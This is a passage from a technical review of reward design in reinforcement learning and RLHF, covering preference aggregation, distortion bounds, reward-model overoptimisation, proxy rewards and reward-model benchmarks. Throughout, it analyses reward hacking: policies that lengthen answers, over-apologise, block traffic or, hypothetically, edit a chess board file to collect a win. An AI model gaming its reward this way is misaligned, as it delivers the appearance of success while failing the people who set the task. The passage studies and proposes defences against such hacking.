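| Food alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Correct in every layout |
| Best found by Singh and colleagues | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | Highest fitness for their learner |
| One expert's final choice | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Correct with food near water, wrong with food far away |
| Another expert's attempt | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 46 fed steps per episode with DDQN, almost none with A2C |
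| From the large search | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | 47 fed steps per episode at γ = 0.8, 6 at γ = 0.99 |

These results all come from one small gridworld, as Booth and colleagues point out. Reward design might be less error-prone in larger tasks, though it is hard to see why experts would find it easier there.

### Scoring a reward by its rankings

These tests all required a policy for each reward function, and in most of them Booth and colleagues knew what the true reward was. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a measure that needs neither. A person ranks some trajectories, which are records of complete runs, and the reward function ranks the same trajectories by their returns. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is the agreement between the two rankings:

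(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. Unlike EPIC and STARC, it doesn't require a true reward function for comparison. Potential shaping leaves it unchanged only if the two runs in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states.

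In one example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward function agrees with people's preferences on the other five. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

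The result depends on including the gamble. Without it, the remaining three pairs agree, so the same reward function scores a perfect 1. If the only comparison is between the gamble and staying parked, it scores −1. Muslimani and colleagues warn that using trajectories from only one region of the environment can leave errors elsewhere undetected, and they recommend choosing different kinds of trajectories.

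They also checked how many trajectories are enough. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories had a correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and with 100 trajectories this rose to 0.98. But every trajectory came from partly trained agents in a single layout, with food and water in adjacent corners. The check therefore shows that a small sample can stand in for a large one from the same source, but not whether either sample would reveal the errors that Booth and colleagues found when food and water were far apart.

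The coefficient does seem to help people design rewards. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time if not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The comparison runs came from agents trained with several different reward functions, so the designers had a varied set of landings to learn from.

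In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used the coefficient to judge reward functions without training policies on them. Their method, EARS, has language models propose features that might matter, then learns their weights from preferences between imagined outcomes. They tested it on simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. In one insulin task, reward functions that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27 on average. With EARS, where a language model judged the imagined outcomes from the same description, the score was 0.85.

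Each score came from 500 trajectories, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected at different stages of training a policy on the true reward. They argue that training a policy on every candidate would take too much compute, and that if the set of trajectories is large and diverse enough, the coefficient tests how a reward function ranks all of them instead of just the best ones. These are good reasons to use the coefficient, but training a policy on the true reward does not steer it towards behaviour that only a faulty proxy would reward. The 500 trajectories can therefore leave out the runs that matter most, much as the random and expert data did not reveal the flaw in Mirage.

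Suppose a proxy reward ranks 500 trajectories correctly, so its rank correlation coefficient with the true reward is 1. If we add a disastrous trajectory that the proxy ranks first and the true reward ranks last, the two rewards disagree on 500 of the 125,250 pairs, and the coefficient falls only to 0.992. Yet a policy that maximised the proxy would choose the disastrous trajectory if it could find it. A high coefficient is therefore only weak evidence that a reward is safe to maximise.

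The coefficient removes the need to train a policy on each candidate reward, but the evaluation still depends on data because someone has to choose the trajectories. That can be an improvement, since people can inspect a list of trajectories and add to it, but they can't inspect the environments an author had in mind.

### Rewards that travel well

Someone who wants to judge rewards on their own could reply with the example of chess. A reward of one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss is right against any opponent and from any opening, and it doesn't need rewriting when engineers switch to a new learning algorithm.

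This reward has two advantages over Alice's. It directly states what people want from a chess program, so there is no gap between proxy and true reward. The rules also determine the result of every finished game, so the program will never reach a position that the author forgot to cover. A reward for capturing pieces would lack the first advantage, because it specifies a way to win, and a bad one in positions that call for a sacrifice. Booth and colleagues quote the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

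The food-only reward in Hungry-Thirsty follows this advice, and it remains correct however far apart the food and water are. It was also the best of the experts' 107 reward functions for both PPO and A2C. But this was the only one of the six pairs of algorithms to share a best reward function, and a reward for food alone did very poorly with Singh and colleagues' Q-learning agents. A reward can therefore state the task correctly across environments and still be hard to learn from. Likewise, a chess beginner who plays only grandmasters will score zero in every game and learn nothing from the reward, so someone still has to choose suitable opponents.

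Booth and colleagues therefore recommend writing two versions of the reward function, one to define the task and one, treated as an adjustable setting, to help a particular algorithm learn it. People could then judge the first without knowing the algorithm, and would expect to change the second whenever the algorithm changed.

A reward for winning at chess works only where the rules of chess hold. If a chess program could edit the file that records the board, it could collect the point for a win without playing well, and the reward would no longer describe what people want. A pandemic policy has no rules that define a win, so whoever writes the reward has to decide how to weigh infections against the burdens of a lockdown. A new vaccine or a deadlier variant could then make a policy that scored well last year the wrong one to follow.

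## Does a reward learned from human preferences depend on which comparisons were collected?

People who can't say how many infections a month of lockdown is worth may still know which of two outcomes they prefer. RLHF relies on this ability. Annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model turns many such choices into scores. We can safely read these scores as measurements of the answers themselves only if people's choices fit the formula that converts them into scores.

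### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that the chance of an annotator choosing answer y over answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Engineers find the scores by minimising

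L(r) = − sum over comparisons of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so only differences count.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, this loss is, apart from constants, the average KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If some r reproduces all the actual probabilities, every divergence is zero and the best fit doesn't depend on the weights, much as the RLHF optimum didn't depend on the prompt weights. Otherwise, the weights determine how the fit trades off errors on different pairs.

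Even when the model is right, the choice of pairs affects precision. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) assume that Bradley–Terry holds and prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The bounds depend on the pairs only through a matrix that measures how informative they are. Han and colleagues recommend generating many answers and paying annotators to compare only the most informative pairs, since answers are cheap to generate and human labels are expensive. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends the idea to choosing which annotator to ask. This is good advice if the model is right, but if it is wrong, choosing informative pairs also changes the scores that the fit converges to.

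### Three answers and two winners

Suppose annotators compare three answers to one prompt. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 50% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these figures, because the first two imply that A beats C 93% of the time. But the figures can arise even if every annotator is consistent, for example if 50% rank the answers A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, A, B.

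Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, derive the condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy. It amounts to requiring that the scores predict, for each answer, the number of wins it actually had. The table applies this condition to 300 comparisons, with C's score set to 0.

| | 100 comparisons of each pair | 240 of A–B, 30 of A–C, 30 of B–C |
|---|---|---|
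| Wins for A | 60 + 50 = 110 | 144 + 15 = 159 |
| Wins for B | 40 + 90 = 130 | 96 + 27 = 123 |
| Wins for C | 50 + 10 = 60 | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| Fitted score of A | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Fitted score of B | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Predicted wins for A | 100·σ(−0.28) + 100·σ(0.71) = 43 + 67 = 110 | 240·σ(0.28) + 30·σ(0.99) = 137 + 22 = 159 |

B ranks first with equal sampling, but A ranks first when most of the pairs are A–B. The annotators and their opinions are the same in both columns, and more data would not remove the difference. Training magnifies it. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and the KL penalty β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces B about 17 times as often as A under the equal-sampling scores, and A about 17 times as often as B under the scores from mostly A–B pairs.

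The lopsided mix can arise without anyone choosing the pairs deliberately. It arises when engineers draw both answers at random from a pool in which A and B are each eight times as common as C, perhaps because the language model that wrote the pool rarely gives answer C. With random draws, B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A does if C makes up less.

### Annotators the model cannot tell apart

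In this example, knowing who made each choice would explain the whole pattern, but the reward model sees only the prompt and the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It can be the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following, or their passing errors of judgement. They prove that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks answers by their Borda count:

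Borda(y) = average over alternatives y′ of P(y beats y′).

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version, in which y′ comes from whatever distribution supplied the candidates. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie, B's Borda count is 0.60 and A's is 0.53 when the three answers are equally common. When A and B are each eight times as common as C, B's count falls to 0.48 and A's rises to 0.55.

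One could argue that A should win either way, since no answer beats it head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda-like aggregation can fail to choose even an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Many developers also reduce the annotators' choices on each pair to the majority choice before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win, which would put A first even with equal sampling. So a step that looks like cleaning the data can change the winner too.

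Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority need that information badly, but each person's choice counts once, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank answers by average utility, so improving the fitting method can't reliably solve this problem.

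### How much can go wrong

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. In their set-up, every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by a number k. The larger k is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. A method's distortion is the worst case, over all populations of users, of

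(average utility of the best allowed policy) / (average utility of the policy the method produces).

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. The allowed policies are those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(k) = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

however many users take part. If people choose their least preferred answer over their favourite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and D(k) is 2.34.

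The proof uses a population in which a small minority assigns a utility of 1 to one special answer and 0 to all others. Everyone else assigns 0 to the special answer and a tiny positive utility to the others. With the right group sizes, each answer in every pair is preferred half the time, so the comparisons don't reveal which answer is special, even though its average utility is D(k) times that of any other.

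*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) presents a game-theoretic alternative to RLHF. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates how often people choose one over the other. Training then aims for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. In the three-answer example, always giving A is such a policy, and so is giving C up to a fifth of the time and A otherwise. This stays true whatever the mix of pairs, provided annotators compare each pair often enough to estimate its win rate.

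| Setting | Distortion of RLHF | Distortion of Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on distance from the reference policy | At least about k when k is large, at most D(k)² | D(k) |
| KL limit, candidates drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with k | D(k) |
| KL limit, any distribution of pairs | No upper limit | D(k) |

The exponential case depends on the comparisons mostly involving an answer that the policy rarely gives. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve c, which most people love. A tiny minority loves b, and the majority mildly prefers a to b. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that b does slightly better than a against c, so the fitted reward scores b above a. Now suppose the reference policy almost never gives c, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy from giving it much more often. The trained policy then has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b,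 although a has a far higher average utility. Direct comparisons of a and b would favour a nearly three times out of four, but there are too few of them to affect the scores.

These worst cases don't establish how RLHF performs on ordinary data. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the candidates come from the reference policy, which is a common way to collect comparisons.

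### Experiments that change the comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They fitted one reward model to each set of choices and a third to both, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model fitted to helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the combined model. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers.

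Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, kept the simulated annotators the same and added near-copies of some answers. The prompt was "Describe Paris", and a language model played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original answers, the reward model gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. With the near-copies added, it gave its highest average score to descriptions about art. Procaccia and colleagues designed this case to illustrate the problem and don't claim to know how common it is.

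Candidates can also be too similar to reveal what people disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, only 15% of four-answer sets sampled from ordinary language models included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers then trained models to favour particular values, using the same prompts and AI judge but different candidates. Models trained on ordinary candidates beat the originals little more often than chance, while those trained on the deliberately varied candidates won about 70–90% of the time. The study measured trained policies, so it doesn't isolate the reward model, but the cause is clear enough: you can't learn how much someone would like a religious answer by having them compare two secular ones.

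Pukdee and colleagues fitted the same simple reward model to 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested all four versions on one set of general-purpose questions. Accuracy ranged from 74% for Anthropic's dataset to 82% for UltraFeedback, which was also the source of the test questions. The datasets differ in prompts, answers and annotators, so the eight-point difference can't be attributed to the choice of pairs alone.

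### Balanced samples and richer models

A defender of the reward function could say that this shows the need for better data collection. If engineers sampled answers widely and evenly, the reward would no longer depend on which answers happened to be in the pool, and would again describe the answers themselves.

Procaccia and colleagues offer a method that partly achieves this. They weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so two near-copies split one weight. In the Paris experiment, this kept the average scores for the three topics roughly the same after the copies were added. But someone still has to define the space and the distance between answers, and those choices determine the weights. In the three-answer example, equal weights favour B, but nothing about the answers or the annotators makes equal weights correct.

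A preference model needs no such weights, at least with plenty of data on every pair. Munos and colleagues say only that it "essentially" doesn't depend on the distribution of answers. But it doesn't score single answers, so it provides no reward function to judge by itself. It also depends on who the annotators are. That is easier to defend than depending on which answers were compared, because different populations want different things, while including eight paraphrases of an answer in a dataset doesn't change what anyone wants.

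Other methods keep the scores and try to account for the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range indicates hidden context. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, one version scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, down from 25% for the ordinary combined model, but lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. Their method can detect disagreement without identifying its source, but someone has to decide to judge answers by the most pessimistic score.

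If the system knows which groups its users belong to, it can give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound D(k) to every group on a predefined list, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give. But if group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences, D(k) is still the best possible guarantee.

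Learning individual tastes is harder. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs good answers that differ mainly in whether they meet one user's stated needs. The best general-purpose model, which saw nothing about the user, picked the right answer at most 76% of the time. Reward models fitted for personalisation did worse, with none above 68%. However, Ma and colleagues had only one question per user, so they had to adapt methods designed for several.

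## Does accuracy on existing data survive training against the reward?

A reward model trained on carefully collected comparisons may score held-out answers accurately, but those answers came from older policies. Training moves the new policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores too highly. The data therefore shift towards the reward model's mistakes, even if the prompts stay the same.

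### How training magnifies errors

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy's probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This magnifies mistakes in r. In the earlier example, where β was 0.1, the probability of an answer that the reward model overrated by 0.5 rose from 0.1% to 13%.

Errors that cancel out on the fitting data therefore stop cancelling. If the reward model in that example also underrates another, equally rare answer by 0.5, its average error on the reference policy's answers is zero. But the optimal policy almost never gives the underrated answer, so its answers score about 0.065 too high on average.

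### A limit on the error after training

For rewards between 0 and 1, Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how large this average error can become. Let e(x, y) be the reward model's error on prompt x and answer y. Let w(x, y) be how many times as common that pair is under the trained policy as in the fitting data. The average error under the trained policy equals the average of w · e over the fitting data, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most

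√(average of w²) · √(average of e²),

where both averages are over the fitting data. The square root of the average of e² is the reward model's root-mean-square error. The other factor is the coverage coefficient C, which equals √(1 + χ²). Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one.

If the root-mean-square error is 0.02 and the distributions are identical, w is 1 everywhere, C is 1 and the limit is 0.02. If the average of w² is instead 2,500, C is 50 and the limit is 1, which is the whole range of the reward and so doesn't rule out any error.

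The worst case can occur. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on one answer in 2,500, which it scores 1 when the correct score is 0. Its root-mean-square error is √(1/2,500), or 0.02. A policy that always gives that answer has w = 2,500 there and w = 0 elsewhere, so the average of w² is 2,500, and every score the policy receives is wrong by 1. Engineers would need to know where the errors are, as well as their average size, to get a better guarantee.

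Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for answers. If tax questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but half of the training prompts, the prompt factor is about 5. This raises the limit from 0.02 to 0.10 before the policy's answers change.

A strong KL penalty limits the answer factor. The optimal policy makes no answer more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before, so the factor is at most exp(1/(2β)), which is 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 148 at β = 0.1. Lowering β raises this limit but also lets the policy concentrate on better answers. Higuchi and colleagues derive a range of β that balances the two effects in a simplified neural reward model.

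The limit doesn't apply if the policy gives answers that had no chance of appearing in the fitting data. Engineers also usually can't measure the root-mean-square error, because comparisons between answers don't reveal their true scores. A large C shows only that a large error is possible.

### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens in practice. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, set aside a tenth for validation, and fitted proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the rest. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning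 or best-of-n sampling.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. A larger b brings the decline sooner, and larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 drafts, then found that it held with up to 60,000.

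More comparisons also helped, although proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence.

Random noise in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings a fixed fraction of a point of true reward:

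Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)].

This fraction is always positive, so the true reward should keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues instead attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike those in the fitting data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to favour length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping.

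These results are from 2022, with GPT-3-style models and a reward model as the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports a similar decline for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Refitting the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had predicted something like this. By their formula, k rounds add b·d·log k to the gold score, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey also reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score do better on validation data than those that score directly, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when engineers use the models to train policies.

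Training against a proxy reward may not raise the true reward even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a run with a legal-reasoning model in which the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four patterns for best-of-n and similar methods. The true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's theorem allows at most one turning point, but it seems to need an extra assumption about how true reward varies with the proxy score. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers the proxy ranks in the bottom half, 0 between the 50th and 99th percentiles, 1 between the 99th and 99.99th, and 0 above that. The average true reward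 then falls from 0.51 with one draft to 0.10 with ten, rises to 0.92 with 300, and falls almost to 0 with 100,000, so an engineer who stopped at the first decline would miss the peak.

### Proxies that depend on a base policy

Almost any imperfect reward is hackable under the strict definition, which compares all policies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more practical definition that takes the data into account through a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or the language model before RLHF. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

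In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed block the slip road, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on their driving did not predict this failure.

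Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. Let ρ be the correlation under the base policy. Let G_true and G_proxy be a policy's gains over the base policy in the two rewards, in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. Then

G_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ G_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ],

where χ² now compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the policy gains 1.2 standard deviations on the proxy. If χ² is 2.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the guaranteed gain is zero, and beyond that the true reward may fall. The theorem doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does.

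This suggests penalising χ² during training. The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares the trained policy's actions with the base policy's in each state, but not how often each policy reaches that state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy can keep its actions close to the base policy's by giving slightly less insulin at every step, while the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states takes that drift into account. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, penalising states as well as actions makes no difference, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets. The choice of χ² over KL still matters, since χ² penalises answers that were very rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL does.

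The table gives the true reward in five tests, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Test | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
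| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes (small grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

In every test, the proxy correlated with the true reward, yet training on it without a penalty produced a policy worse than the base policy. The χ² penalty prevented this, but in the pandemic simulation the policy still missed most of the possible improvement. These results also use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, of those tried, and engineers who can't observe that reward would have to choose the strength some other way. In the RLHF test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation.

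### Rewards that held up

Some learned rewards stay accurate during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge with about 27 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a solution to a maths problem has the correct final answer, without access to the answer key. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from other models, froze it, and used its probabilities as the reward for training a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They also measured the judge's on-policy accuracy by checking all 25,600 answers from the run against the key.

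Calibration error is the average gap between a judge's predicted probabilities and the actual share of correct answers. It was 0.074 for this judge and 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model, in a separate run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout, with no sign of the widening gap that Gao and colleagues found. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% from training on the answer key and 72.8% from random rewards.

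The judge slightly underrated answers on average, which probably helped, since underrated answers give a policy little to exploit. But it overrated them when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy only on 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed. There the frozen judge gave an average probability of 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were right. Even then they found no hacking, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%. The trained model reached 74.1%, against 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be chance.

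This is good evidence that a reward model can survive some optimisation. It is less clear how much, because the main run lasted only 100 steps, the experiment covered only maths, and the judge was about 16 times the size of the model it was judging. A policy as capable as its judge might find errors in the judge that this smaller policy could not.

Another approach is to let training expose the errors and then correct them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a hand-written proxy reward and a reference policy. They train a policy on the proxy, collect preferences between its runs and the reference policy's, and learn a correction to add to the proxy. The fitting method favours corrections that lower the reward of transitions the proxy overrated and leave other rewards unchanged. They then train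 a new policy on the corrected reward and repeat the process.

They tested the repair on the same traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato simulations. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, and it still worked when the reference policy was random. When they trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations. In the glucose simulation it eventually deteriorated, so the repair lasted only for a certain amount of optimisation. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, and real people would probably be less consistent.

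The reward can also keep changing while the policy trains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. The paper proposes using the policy's internal activations to update the reward model during training. This may well keep the scores accurate, but it leaves no fixed reward function to approve in advance.

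### Which errors grow

A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to which of its errors training will magnify. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot against an instruction. When the task was to open the middle drawer, Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and attempts that opened the wrong drawer 0.61. The average across all attempts was 0.32, because most failures achieved very little.

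Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, this falls to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because most failures are easy to recognise. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, and to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

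The exponential formula explains why both rates rose. When optimisation is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for the outcomes it competes with. Opening the wrong drawer could therefore become more common by scoring higher than the robot's usual clumsy attempts, even if it scored lower than success.

In another task the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one beside it. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the wrong cube instead of the right one. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. With the same reward model and instruction, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the wrong cube was in that position, and reduced it from 18% to zero when the cubes were swapped.

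Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check that engineers can run before training. They score a few hundred of the starting policy's attempts, sort them by outcome, and compare the average scores. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. A repaired reward, which scores each attempt after the simulator has put back any object that the instruction didn't mention, also passed the check. Training on that reward no longer increased the wrong-object failures.

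The check can only find failures that the starting policy already produces. Human drivers rarely block a slip road, so a few hundred samples of their driving would probably contain no example of it. Engineers would have to train a policy on the reward and examine its behavior, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do.

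## Do reward-model benchmarks predict the result of training?

Training a separate policy on every candidate reward model is expensive, so engineers usually compare the models on a benchmark first. A reward-model benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts, each with better and worse answers. A model's result is the percentage of prompts on which it gives the better answer the highest score. The benchmark's builders chose the prompts and answers, which may be quite unlike those in the engineer's own training run.

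How much this matters may depend on how the reward model is used. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only has to give its highest score to a good draft, but in reinforcement learning every score affects the policy.

### How RewardBench 2 works

Earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished language models, so a correlation between scores on the two could reflect the shared prompts. To avoid this, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They also checked that none of these prompts overlapped with 20 widely used tests.

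The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u"), maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Apart from that last group, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. Language models wrote most of the answers, sometimes with deliberate errors. For the factual questions, for instance, Malik and colleagues told some models to include subtle mistakes. Reward models did worse when all the wrong answers contained natural mistakes, the kind a policy in training will mostly make.

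The final score is an unweighted average over the six domains, so maths counts for a sixth of it even if an engineer's users never ask about maths.

Malik and colleagues tested the benchmark against best-of-N sampling. They used one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to select the answer it scored highest. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. They had also tried generating answers with stronger models, but so many of those answers were right that the selection revealed less about the reward model. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to selecting among answers from a fairly weak model.

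### Seventeen reward models in training

They then used 17 reward models of their own to train the same Tulu model by reinforcement learning. The Tulu model's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. The best-of-16 column below uses a different set of tests, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Score after training |
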